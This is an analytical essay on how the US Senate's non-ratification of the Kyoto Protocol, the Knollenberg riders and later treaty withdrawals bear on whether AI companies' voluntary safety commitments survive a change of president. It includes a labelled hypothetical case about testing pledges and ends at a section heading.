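# The US Senate's non-ratification of the Kyoto Protocol as a precedent for AI developers' voluntary commitments

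## What is being compared, and what would count as a commitment surviving

The Kyoto Protocol is a 1997 international treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. The United States signed it under President Bill Clinton in November 1998, rejected it under President George W. Bush in March 2001, and never became a party. The case is a standard example of a recurring problem in American politics, in which one president gives or obtains a promise, the next does not want it, and the people who relied on it have to work out what remains of it.

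Promises about artificial intelligence (AI) now raise the same problem. From July 2023, leading AI companies made eight pledges on safety, security and trust to President Joe Biden's administration, and in January 2025 Donald Trump succeeded him. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed another accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as voluntary and as pointing towards self-regulation. A later president may care as little about that accord as Bush did about Kyoto.

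The Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging a 5 per cent cut from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012 (UNFCCC, *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*). The American target was a 7 per cent cut, and developing countries had no binding targets (Fletcher 2005, *Global Climate Change*, a report to Congress). The AI pledges come from frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

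### How the United States makes a promise

American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers, who use it for any binding agreement between states. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) defines a treaty in American usage as a binding agreement that the executive branch negotiates and signs, two-thirds of the senators present approve, and the president then ratifies. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty, and the Senate's vote gives permission to do so.

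Treaties in the narrow sense, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, account for less than 7 per cent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Most of the rest are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without that vote. The president's authority to make them may come from a statute, an earlier treaty, or the Constitution alone. In the last case, called a "sole" executive agreement, the president may accept only obligations that a president has the constitutional power to carry out unaided, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020).

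A political commitment creates no legal obligation. Mulligan cites the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 nations made promises about borders, human rights and other matters. *A Remedy for Congressional Exclusion* (Harrington 2016) gives an example from climate policy, the Copenhagen Accord. Such documents can carry moral and political weight, and governments often choose this form deliberately. They have to make that choice clear in the text, because State Department rules generally presume that an international agreement is binding unless it provides otherwise.

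How a promise was made strongly affects how a later president can leave it. Mulligan reports general agreement among lawyers that a president who can conclude an executive agreement alone can also end it alone, and the same reasoning covers political commitments. For example, Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change by executive agreement, Trump withdrew the country in his first term, and Biden rejoined. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Kyoto Protocol Can Tell Us About How Treaties Are Made* presents these reversals as the drawback of avoiding the Senate.

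Much of the confusion about Kyoto starts with what signing a treaty does. Some signatures bind a state at once, but most large modern treaties provide for ratification afterwards. Bradley (2011), in *Treaty Signature*, calls signing such a treaty a "simple signature", which commits the state neither to ratify nor to comply. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The United States has not joined the Vienna Convention but appears to accept this rule as customary law. Bradley finds almost no state practice that would clarify what the duty requires, and it lasts only until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

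The Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol. Neither Clinton nor Bush submitted it, as the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, a paper hostile to Kyoto, acknowledges. The common shorthand that the Senate rejected Kyoto or refused to ratify it is therefore inaccurate. The Council on Foreign Relations uses a version of it, writing that the Senate "wouldn't sign on". The vote that people remember was on the Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), a sense-of-the-Senate resolution, which states an opinion and has no legal force. Senators passed it on 25 July 1997, four and a half months before negotiators in Kyoto adopted the protocol.

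The correction matters to anyone who wants to use Kyoto as a precedent. One president signed the protocol but did not ask the Senate for consent, and the next, Bush, dropped it in 2001. If the Senate had voted it down, the case would be about a legislature overruling a president. Because the United States had never ratified the protocol, Bush had no treaty obligation to break, beyond whatever Article 18 required in the meantime. Kyoto is therefore direct evidence of what a new president can do to a commitment that has been signed but not ratified, and much weaker evidence about ratified ones.

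### Promises by states and promises by companies

The main difficulty with the comparison is that Kyoto bound states, while companies make the AI pledges. If the United States had ratified the protocol, Congress and the federal agencies would still have had to turn a national target into rules or incentives for power stations, factories and vehicles. The Senate anticipated this and asked in its resolution that any such treaty come with an explanation of the legislation or regulation it might need.

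A company's voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and no regulator enforces as such. It covers the company's own conduct, and the company can begin acting on it the next day. It doesn't need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, the obstacle that stopped Kyoto, but this also means that no legislature has committed to upholding it if the company changes its mind.

The two cases also differ in who came under new leadership. When Bush replaced Clinton, he took over the government that had made the Kyoto promise. When Trump replaced Biden, he took over the government that had received the AI companies' promises, and the companies still had the same managers, investors and competitors the day after the inauguration. We therefore can't infer from the fate of the American signature that a company will drop its pledge.

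Writers on AI governance have met a similar problem with other treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that borrow from nuclear governance and lists the prominent role of non-state actors in AI among the common criticisms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats climate agreements as both a warning and a possible model, but adds that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate competitive stakes. The point about diverse actors holds for AI as a whole but is less clear at the frontier, where a president could gather much of the American industry in one room. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the companies that signed in 2026.

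It follows that there are two comparisons to run, and that they need different evidence.

- Kyoto belongs beside international AI agreements. Here governments promise things to one another, and the forms of American law described above apply directly.
- Companies' climate pledges belong beside companies' AI pledges. Here the questions are whether firms did what they had promised, and whether they went on doing it when a different president sat in the White House.

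American history offers material for both. Fletcher records that in February 2002, after dropping Kyoto, Bush announced a climate policy that relied on voluntary domestic action and aimed to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 18 per cent over ten years. Dropping the treaty thus gave company pledges a larger role.

Even the comparison between states may not hold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes researchers who doubt that new AI agreements or institutions are feasible in the near future, and who would rather strengthen the existing mix of United Nations bodies, standards organisations, safety institutes and summits. If they are right, governments may never put an AI treaty like Kyoto before the Senate, and the Paris Agreement and the Copenhagen Accord would then be closer precedents.

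Company pledges also lack a public register like the one for treaties. The United Nations records the date of every signature and ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. A US law that took effect in September 2023 requires the executive branch to report certain non-binding documents to Congress and publish them. But as Mulligan describes it, the law covers documents made with foreign governments, international organisations and other foreign entities, which would not include an American company's promise to the US president. Anyone checking whether such a promise still exists has to look at company websites, archived government pages and executives' public statements.

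### Four tests of survival

People who disagree about whether a commitment survived are often looking at different things, so it helps to split the question into four.

1. Does the text still stand? The promise passes if nobody has revoked, replaced or deleted it.
2. Do the government offices behind it still work? Many pledges assume an agency that receives reports, tests products or keeps a list. The office needs staff, money and a mandate, and a name on a door does not count.
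3. Does the company still affirm the promise? The affirmation has to come after the change of government. For a promise between states, the new government takes the company's place in this test.
4. Does the promised conduct continue?

The tests run roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Anyone can look up a text, but conduct may be hidden inside a company, and the promise may be too vague for anyone to tell what would count as keeping it.

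Climate policy shows how much the answers to these tests can differ. The Kyoto Protocol has 192 parties, and the United Nations still lists the American signature of 12 November 1998, with no date of ratification. Kyoto easily passes the first test, but we can't infer anything about American emissions from that. By contrast, the United States did ratify the 1992 climate convention, which included a voluntary pledge by the industrialised countries to bring emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. By 1995, according to Fletcher, it was becoming apparent that the United States and Japan would miss that target. Clinton, who was then president, favoured action on climate change, so conduct fell short even with the text and official support in place, and a hostile successor cannot explain the failure.

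An invented example shows how the tests can give different results for an AI company. Suppose a developer, Harrow AI, promises a president that it will give each new model to a federal testing office thirty days before release and publish a summary of the results. Two years later, a president of the other party takes office, and the new White House moves the pledge to an archive page without revoking it. Congress cuts the testing office's budget, the testers find other jobs, and the office stops accepting models. Harrow's chief executive tells a newspaper that the company stands by its word. Before its next release, Harrow hires a private firm to test the model for nine days and publishes one paragraph on the results.

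The text stands and the company affirms it, but the office has failed. The conduct has partly failed. An outsider still tests the model, but for less than a third of the promised time, and the company is paying the tester. A journalist could truthfully report either that Harrow had kept up outside testing after the change of government or that federal testing had collapsed.

Suppose instead that a state legislature has meanwhile passed a law requiring thirty days of outside testing, and Harrow complies in full. The testing continues, but the pledge may have had nothing to do with it, since Harrow would be fined if it stopped. Large customers or insurers could have the same effect by demanding test results. The fourth test therefore needs a companion question about what the company would have done without the pledge. That question is usually the hardest to answer, and how to interpret much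 of the evidence on voluntary programmes depends on the answer.

Of these tests, conduct matters most to someone who cares about the safety of AI systems. The text, the office and the affirmation matter mainly because they help produce that conduct. But a closed office or a deleted page can also serve as a warning well before anyone can measure a change in what a company does.

### What a single case can prove

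One historical case can refute a general claim, as Kyoto refutes the claim that an American signature commits the next president to join a treaty. A well-documented case can also show, step by step, how a promise fails, which helps readers see where another promise might fail.

Kyoto alone cannot show how often commitments survive. It is famous because it failed, so choosing precedents by their fame selects for failures. Researchers who want design lessons for AI have tended to consider a wider range of cases. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews several international agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares the troubles of climate policy with the Montreal Protocol, which successfully addressed damage to the ozone layer.

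Kyoto also cannot show by itself how much a change of government matters, because the protocol was stuck before Bush took office. Clinton's administration had indicated that it would not send the text to the Senate until developing countries made meaningful commitments, and Fletcher, writing in 2005, found that none of the largest developing countries had shown a willingness to make them. A Democratic president taking office in 2001 would have faced the same senators and the same lack of commitments. That president might have kept negotiating where Bush stopped, but there is no strong reason to think that ratification would have followed. Separating the effect of a new president from that of a hostile Senate requires agreements that the Senate had already approved, or that never needed its approval, when the presidency changed hands.

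## The official record: how the Kyoto Protocol failed in Washington, 1997 to 2001

The Senate set its terms for a climate treaty before it had one to vote on. In Berlin in 1995, the countries that had joined the 1992 climate convention agreed on the Berlin Mandate, a brief for negotiating what became the Kyoto Protocol. Industrialised countries would accept limits on their emissions after 2000, while developing countries, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, would accept no new commitments. From July 1996, American officials wanted the limits to be legally binding.

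Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, objected and sponsored the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Hagel chaired two days of hearings in June 1997, and the Committee on Foreign Relations approved the resolution by voice vote on 17 July. The full Senate passed it 95 to 0 eight days later, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*.

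### The Senate's terms

The U.S. Senate advised against signing any climate agreement, in Kyoto or later, that set new limits for industrialised countries without also imposing "new specific scheduled commitments" on developing countries in the same period. It also advised against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Both conditions applied to signature as well as ratification, which later accounts often omit.

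The condition on developing countries contradicted the Berlin Mandate, so no text agreed at Kyoto could meet that condition unless other governments agreed to reopen the mandate. Senators knew this, since the resolution's preamble described both the mandate and the State Department's plan to take up limits for developing countries only after Kyoto. The wording allowed some flexibility, because a country could "limit or reduce" its emissions. A promise to let emissions grow more slowly might therefore have been enough if it included numbers and dates.

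The condition on economic harm set no threshold. Instead, senators asked for a detailed analysis of the financial costs of any agreement a president submitted for their consent. Clinton never submitted the protocol, so he was never formally required to provide the analysis, but its absence became one of the main complaints against him.

The preamble also called for a bipartisan group of senators to follow the negotiations. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) described this degree of oversight as unusual. The Senate's leaders set up the group with Hagel as chairman, and several members travelled to Kyoto with the American delegation. The White House had the Senate's terms in writing more than four months before the conference, and senators were in Kyoto when the American negotiators agreed to different terms.

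### Clinton's looser test

Clinton announced the American negotiating position on 22 October 1997 in *Remarks at the National Geographic Society* (Clinton, 1997). He proposed a binding target of returning to 1990 emissions between 2008 and 2012, but promised that the United States would take on no binding obligations unless key developing nations would "meaningfully participate". This test was much looser than the Senate's. A foreign government could arguably meet it by hosting an American-funded clean power project, whereas Byrd and Hagel wanted that government to accept a limit on its own country's emissions.

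In the same speech, Clinton said the country could not wait for a ratified treaty before acting. He asked for tax cuts and research spending worth up to $5 billion over five years, credit for companies that cut emissions early, and more efficient energy use by the federal government. A broad domestic market in emission permits, which would have made the binding target enforceable at home, would come only after a decade of experience with these softer measures.

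Hagel and Larry Craig, a Republican from Idaho, replied in the Senate the next day (Congressional Record, 1997). Hagel said the remark about not waiting went against the Senate's constitutional role. Craig addressed foreign legislators, reminding them that an American president is not a prime minister and does not speak for a majority in Congress.

The constitutional charge was a weak objection to Clinton's proposal. A president can ask Congress for tax cuts without a treaty, and Congress can refuse. A 2002 Congressional Research Service report on the protocol's legal questions noted that Congress could even have passed measures matching the protocol's obligations on its own authority, without ratification. Craig's warning was more useful, because foreign governments in Kyoto were about to accept an emissions target from a delegation that could not secure the Senate's consent.

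There is good evidence that the administration knew this. On 3 October, Hagel told the Senate that Timothy Wirth, the under secretary of state in charge of climate talks, had briefed the monitoring group that week (Congressional Record, 1997). By Hagel's account, Wirth thought it very unlikely that any treaty signed in Kyoto would include developing nations. Hagel opposed the treaty and the meeting was private, but a public statement supports his account. In the week of Clinton's speech, Mark Hambley, the American negotiator in Bonn, said in a prepared release that the US proposal placed no new substantive commitments on developing countries for the time being.

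### What Byrd objected to

Governments adopted the protocol on 11 December 1997. It set the American target at 7 per cent below 1990 levels, whereas Clinton had proposed a return to 1990 levels. In *Remarks on the Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change*, Clinton (1997) called it a very good agreement but wished it were "a little stronger" on developing nations' participation. He added that, because of the accounting rules, the 7 per cent target was closer to his original position than it looked.

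Three figures for the size of the American cut were soon in circulation, which let supporters call the target modest and opponents call it drastic, both truthfully. The protocol set the target at 7 per cent below the 1990 level. The administration argued that the real figure was about 3 per cent, because the protocol measured three of the six gases against 1995 instead of 1990 and gave generous credit for forests and other carbon sinks. In *Climate Change*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, Guerrero (1999) cited an official forecast that put the cut at 30 per cent. That forecast compared the target with the level that emissions would otherwise reach in 2010, and it implies that they were on course to rise about a third above their 1990 level.

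Byrd assessed the protocol in a letter to Clinton on 16 December and in a long speech on 29 January 1998, both printed in the Congressional Record (1998). The speech is evidence against reading Byrd–Hagel as a vote against climate policy. Byrd accepted that the risk of serious climate disruption was real. He thought that waiting for absolute confirmation of warming might make it too late to prevent, and he recommended cost-effective measures as a kind of insurance. He also praised at length the American negotiators, who had won international trading in emission credits, credit for projects in developing countries, and a later compliance period than the Europeans wanted.

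He objected to leaving the developing countries out. He expected their emissions to overtake those of the industrialised world in about 2015, and their growth after that to cancel out the rich countries' cuts. He wanted the largest of them to make binding commitments within the same 2008 to 2012 period, though these could be phased in gradually and paced to each country's ability.

Byrd's argument about the economy was less straightforward. He said the protocol met neither of the Senate's conditions, then said nobody yet understood its economic effects. These statements are consistent only if the administration had to prove that the treaty would not seriously harm the economy. The administration had not yet produced a sector-by-sector analysis, so on Byrd's reading it had failed by default.

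He saw "virtually no chance" of winning two-thirds of the Senate and believed Clinton agreed. He therefore asked the president not to sign yet. He thought developing countries might take a signature as proof that the Americans were bluffing, and hold out for longer.

Not all 95 senators shared Byrd's view. Hagel had spent much of his 3 October speech disputing the science of global warming and suggesting that the sun might explain a large part of it. Evidently, both senators who wanted a stronger global treaty and senators who wanted none voted for the resolution. The vote therefore shows how widely senators opposed the terms on offer, but not how many would have supported better terms.

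### A signature without a submission

Clinton pursued the domestic half of his plan through the budget. In February 1998 he asked Congress for a Climate Change Technology Initiative, which combined energy research, tax credits for efficient cars and houses, and money for voluntary programmes at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress approved a good part of it. By the administration's count, that autumn's budget deal provided more than $1 billion for domestic climate work, an increase of a quarter.

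Peter Burleigh, the acting ambassador to the United Nations, signed the protocol in New York on 12 November 1998. The United States was the sixtieth country to sign, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. signs Kyoto global warming treaty*. Gore (1998) wrote in *Statement by Vice President Gore* that signing "imposes no obligations on the United States" and that the president would not submit the text to the Senate without meaningful participation by key developing countries.

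The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998) gives influence as the reason for signing. Negotiators were meeting in Buenos Aires that week to settle the protocol's unfinished rules, and signing would help the United States keep a strong role in that work. The day before, Argentina had become the first developing country to announce that it would accept a binding target, and the administration hoped others would follow.

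This was the opposite of what Byrd had predicted developing countries would do, but events in Buenos Aires were closer to his prediction. *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress* (Schaefer and Antonelli 1998), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that China, India and others had kept their own limits off the agenda. But these countries had refused limits in Kyoto too, eleven months before the United States signed, so the signature can hardly have been the cause.

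Both supporters and opponents of the protocol saw the signature as more significant than the White House's modest description suggested. The Environmental Defense Fund's press release *President Clinton Signs Climate Treaty* (1998) praised the signature and called for immediate action to implement the agreement. Schaefer and Antonelli thought the administration meant to do this without asking the Senate. They also argued that other countries would treat the signature as a binding commitment, although they conceded that it was not legally binding.

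In 1998 CBS News reported that Clinton had ruled out submitting the protocol to the Senate that year because he feared rejection. A defeat would have shown every other government that the United States would not commit to its target, whereas delay let his diplomats keep negotiating the rules. The delay also gave his opponents a simple complaint. Schaefer and Antonelli wrote that if the protocol was good enough to sign, it was good enough to submit.

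### The Knollenberg riders

Congress had other ways to respond and began using them before the United States signed the protocol. Knight (1998) reported in *U.S. Exempts Military from Kyoto Treaty* that the House voted in May 1998 to keep the protocol from restricting the armed forces. Joseph Knollenberg, a Republican from Michigan, then turned to the appropriations rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to use its money for a stated purpose. He told CBS News that he wanted to stop the treaty from coming in by "front door or back door".

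The first Knollenberg rider became law on 21 October 1998, three weeks before Burleigh signed the protocol. It barred the EPA from using its funds "to propose or issue rules, regulations, decrees, or orders" if their purpose was to implement the protocol or prepare to implement it.

Legislators narrowed this wording before the law passed. Guerrero compared the versions and found that the original House version would have stopped the EPA from developing such rules and would have covered rules made in "contemplation" of the protocol. The final law dropped both provisions. House and Senate negotiators explained in their report that the ban applied only to activities based solely on Kyoto, so an EPA measure with another legal basis could go ahead even if it helped meet the Kyoto target. Guerrero concluded that the rider left the agency free to do anything that existing law authorised.

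Congress added similar riders to other spending bills. In June 2000 Knollenberg said that Clinton had signed such language seven times, and the Congressional Research Service (2001) recorded another ban in the agriculture spending act of October 2000. The riders were part of bills that funded whole departments, so a president who objected to one could block it only by vetoing the entire bill.

The sharpest dispute was about programmes that involved no regulation. On 21 June 2000, John Olver, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained that the wording of the EPA rider had stayed the same while the committee's explanation of it had grown much broader. He listed activities that the new explanation might endanger, including research on renewable energy, a programme for efficient new homes and work to reduce methane (Congressional Record, 2000). He proposed an amendment exempting any activity "otherwise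 authorized by law". Knollenberg called the amendment consistent with the position he had held since 1998, and the House adopted it by 314 to 108.

Five days later Olver offered a parallel amendment to the bill funding the Departments of Commerce, Justice and State. This time, according to the Congressional Record (2000), Knollenberg called it a "gutting amendment". Olver protested that only the rider's reach had changed, since it now covered the whole bill instead of one agency. Knollenberg wanted the wider reach. He said he had a sheet of paper listing 24 instances of the State Department implementing the protocol, and two senior House Republicans had recently accused the department and the foreign aid agency, USAID, of the same thing. Wayne Gilchrest, a Republican from Maryland, sided with Olver, saying the amendment would let officials exchange information without bringing Kyoto into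 effect. The House adopted the amendment by 217 to 181.

Olver had the better case on the wording of the law, because a ban on issuing rules does not stop an official from funding a solar panel or giving a talk. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, wrote in its rating of legislators, *2000 Scorecard Vote* (2000), that the rider could have blocked programmes on energy efficiency and public education. That claim goes beyond the rider's text, though it fits Olver's complaint about the committee's explanation.

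A vague ban can still make officials cautious. George Frampton, who coordinated environmental policy for the White House, told a House subcommittee in March 2000 that the problem was uncertainty about the rider's scope. USAID had to issue written guidance warning its staff not to confuse the protocol, which the riders covered, with the 1992 convention, which the United States had ratified and still supported.

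It is harder to say whether the riders stopped anything. The EPA maintained that the Clean Air Act might allow it to regulate carbon dioxide, but told members of Congress that it had no current plans to do so. The members welcomed this as reassurance "in light of the Knollenberg limitation". The rider may have deterred the agency, or the agency might have held back anyway because it faced a hostile Congress and an unratified treaty.

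The riders are relevant to AI pledges because they restricted the government offices responsible for carrying out a promise without changing its text. Congress could pass them with an ordinary majority if the president was unwilling to veto a large spending bill, and could renew them every year. If a company promises to submit its models to a federal testing office, Congress could restrict that office in the same way, even while the president who obtained the promise is still in power.

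### Bush's letter

When Bush took office in January 2001, international talks had stalled after a conference in late 2000 ended without agreement between the European Union and the bloc that included the United States. Many governments hoped to resume the talks in Bonn in May or June. On 6 March, four Republican senators, including Hagel and Craig, asked Bush for his views. He answered a week later in *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (Bush, 2001).

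Bush said he opposed the protocol because it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, from compliance and would cause "serious harm to the U ...". Both reasons closely follow the Senate's conditions, and the quoted phrase is taken almost word for word from Byrd–Hagel. He then cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as proof of a clear consensus that Kyoto was unfair and ineffective.

Bush overstated what the vote showed. Senators had voted before the protocol existed, on the conditions that a future agreement should meet. Byrd had used the same conditions to argue for further negotiation, and he had ended his letter to Clinton by looking forward to commitments from China, India and others. Bush used them to oppose the protocol outright and did not say what changes would make it acceptable. He also cited incomplete knowledge of the causes of climate change, whereas Byrd had been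 willing to act before the science was complete.

The longer part of the letter was about power stations. As a candidate in 2000, Bush had promised mandatory limits on their carbon dioxide emissions. He now rejected those limits, without mentioning his promise, but supported limits on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury. He cited a recent Energy Department report, which found that limiting carbon dioxide as well would push generators from coal to gas and raise electricity prices significantly. He called this "important new information that warrants a reevaluation" and pointed to energy shortages in California.

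Bush also wrote in the letter that carbon dioxide was not a "pollutant" under the Clean Air Act, making this his administration's position. Critics of the EPA in Congress, not all of them Republicans, had for some time pressed the same view on a reluctant Clinton administration. John Dingell, a senior House Democrat from Michigan, had written in 1999 that the legislators who settled the 1990 amendments to the act never agreed to treat carbon dioxide as a pollutant for regulatory purposes.

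Byrd–Hagel did not require Bush's second decision, to drop the limit on power stations. A domestic limit would not have applied to any foreign country, so it could not have exempted one, and it did not need a two-thirds vote. Bush had also promised the limit himself and dropped it less than eight weeks after taking office, so the change of government cannot explain the reversal, although it does explain why the protocol Clinton signed lost the president's support.

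### Weighing the explanations

The exemption of developing countries is the best documented cause of Kyoto's failure in Washington. It appears in the resolution, in Byrd's letter and speech, in the administration's reasons for not submitting the text, and in Bush's letter. It was also enough to block ratification. With all 100 senators present, a treaty needs 67 votes. Even if the five senators who missed the vote in July 1997 had all supported Kyoto, 62 of the 95 who backed the resolution would have had to join them, each deciding that the protocol met the resolution's conditions or that the conditions no longer mattered.

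But the stated reason may not have been the real one. A senator who opposed any limit on fossil fuels had every incentive to cite China, since the objection sounded fair and seemed unlikely to go away. A Senate vote on a treaty that met the condition would have shown which objectors were sincere, but no president ever had such a treaty to submit. Argentina's offer was too small to reveal much.

Cost is difficult to separate from the exemption, because much of the predicted harm came from competition with countries that had no limits. Hagel argued that higher energy prices would make American goods more expensive while Chinese and Mexican goods stayed cheap. Politicians and advocates used widely different estimates. Schaefer and Antonelli warned that families could lose up to $30,000 in income each year, and Knollenberg warned that petrol would rise by 65 or 70 cents a gallon, while Clinton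 expected climate policy to yield profits if done properly. None of these figures is reliable evidence of what the protocol would have cost. But the administration's failure to produce a detailed analysis early on was so damaging because it left undecided senators with little to weigh against the alarming numbers.

Industry lobbied against the agreement. The National Association of Manufacturers and the Nebraska Farm Bureau testified at Hagel's hearings, the railways' trade association wrote to him, and eighteen organisations signed a letter to Clinton opposing it. The trade unions may have had more effect on the size of the vote. Officials of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation and a traditional ally of the Democrats, appeared on both days of the hearings, and Craig described the alliance of labour and business as one of the largest coalitions he had seen in public life. Environmental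 groups also made their case, and Greenpeace dumped barrels of coal and oil on the Capitol steps. Historians would need private correspondence, records of meetings and interviews to establish whether any of these groups changed senators' minds, because a witness list shows only who testified. Senators from coal states may have known what their voters wanted without being lobbied.

The Clinton team's strategy deserves part of the blame. The team negotiated under a mandate that the Senate had rejected 95 to 0, replaced the Senate's test with a weaker one, and signed against the advice of the Democrat whose support it most needed. Each step made the White House look as if it was imposing the protocol on Congress. But if the delegation had insisted on Byrd's terms in Kyoto, it might have come home with no agreement, since China's answer there, as Byrd himself reported, was an unambiguous "no".

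The 2000 election had more effect on how the American commitment ended than on whether the Senate would approve the protocol. Gore, the Democratic candidate, had publicly supported withholding it from the Senate and would probably have kept negotiating in Bonn. Bush abandoned the protocol, and other governments later brought it into force without the United States.

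## Law and statistics: how far Senate ratification protects an agreement

The usual lesson of Kyoto is that an American promise needs the Senate's backing to outlast the president who made it. Two other climate agreements provide a test of that lesson. The United States joined the 2015 Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and Trump has taken the country out of it twice. The Senate did consent to the 1992 climate convention, but in February 2026 his administration gave notice that it would leave that as well.

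### Signing and "unsigning"

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can end this duty by making clear that it will not join. Article 18, which *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose* by Kritsiotis quotes in full, does not require the state to use a particular form, give advance notice or explain its reasons. A state that has ratified a treaty has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, unless entry into force takes unduly long.

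Clinton signed the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, but George W. Bush's administration announced that the United States did not intend to join. The State Department wrote to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan on 6 May 2002 and asked that the UN's treaty lists reflect that intention. Commentators call this "unsigning" and disagree about its precise legal effect.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a signatory from defeating a treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Bush stated his opposition to Kyoto in a 2001 letter to four senators, so he probably did not need to write to the UN as well. The duty would have prevented little anyway. The American target covered emissions from 2008 to 2012, and it is hard to name anything Bush could have done in early 2001 that would have defeated the protocol's purpose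 seven years later. Article 18 gives similarly weak protection to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the Biden administration signed in 2024.

### Leaving a treaty the Senate approved

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one. The question reached the Supreme Court in 1979, after Senator Barry Goldwater and other legislators sued President Jimmy Carter for ending a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan to open formal relations with China. The court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* without a majority opinion. According to Climate Home News' *Legal experts say Trump could quit Paris pact*, four justices thought the dispute was not one for the courts, and one thought the president could terminate treaties.

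So the court never ruled that presidents have this power. It left Carter's decision standing, and later presidents have acted as if the question were settled. In the next case, Representative Dennis Kucinich challenged Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and a district court held in 2002 that the courts could not resolve the issue (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*). Law professor Curtis Bradley said that presidents had made almost all American treaty withdrawals of the past 50 years unilaterally (Schonhardt, 2026, *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*).

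The *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential summary that legal scholars published in 2018, states the mainstream view. Under this view, a president may leave a treaty if international law allows it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress has limited withdrawal.

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, disagrees and proposes a "mirror image rule", under which leaving an agreement takes the same degree of approval from Congress as joining it. Under this rule, Trump would have needed Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to leave the 1992 convention, so ratification would give the protection that the usual lesson of Kyoto assumes. The rule has some common sense behind it, since it is odd that one person can undo what took 67 votes. But no court has adopted it, and half a century of practice contradicts it.

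Writing for The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Bradley argues that the president shares the power to withdraw from treaties with Congress. In his view, a statute can therefore limit withdrawal in advance, and so can a reservation that the Senate attaches when it consents. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, takes the opposite view. In 2019 Congress required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. Nevitt and Patel report that the office responded that this waiting period interfered with the president's "exclusive authority" over treaties and diplomacy.

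A judge who took such a case would probably start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it, with a "zone of twilight" in between where Congress has said nothing. Treaty withdrawal usually falls in that zone, but a clear statute forbidding it would put the president's power at its lowest ebb. Enforcing the statute would still be difficult. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) observes that few scholars have asked what happens if Congress passes such a limit and the president ignores it. Congress could go to court, but the courts have avoided the subject for decades.

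Senate consent therefore does not by itself prevent a president from withdrawing from a treaty. Only a written condition on withdrawal set by legislators might do so, and the Senate wrote none in 1992.

### Paris: in, out, in and out

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. Each country designs its own emissions plan and updates it every five years, whereas under Kyoto each industrialised country had accepted a negotiated target. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* that Obama saw no need for the Senate's consent because, in his view, the agreement did not impose binding legal obligations on the United States. The softer design allowed Obama to avoid the vote that had kept Clinton from submitting Kyoto.

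It also meant that US membership in the Paris Agreement depended on the president alone. The United States signed on 22 April 2016, and its first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, according to a UN spokesman in 21st Century Chronicle. Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a party again on 19 February 2021. The United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) records that the Trump administration gave notice of a second withdrawal on 27 January 2025, effective 27 January 2026.

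The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took almost four years because of Article 28. No party can give notice until three years after the agreement enters into force for that party, and withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump won his first election. He could not give notice until November 2019, and the United States left on the day after the 2020 election, which he lost. The country was outside the agreement for only 107 days.

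That delay came from Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, not from any American institution. The article's three-year wait before a country can give notice began again when the United States rejoined, but it ended in February 2024, eleven months before Trump returned to office, so the second exit took only the one-year notice period.

### The 1992 convention: approved and abandoned

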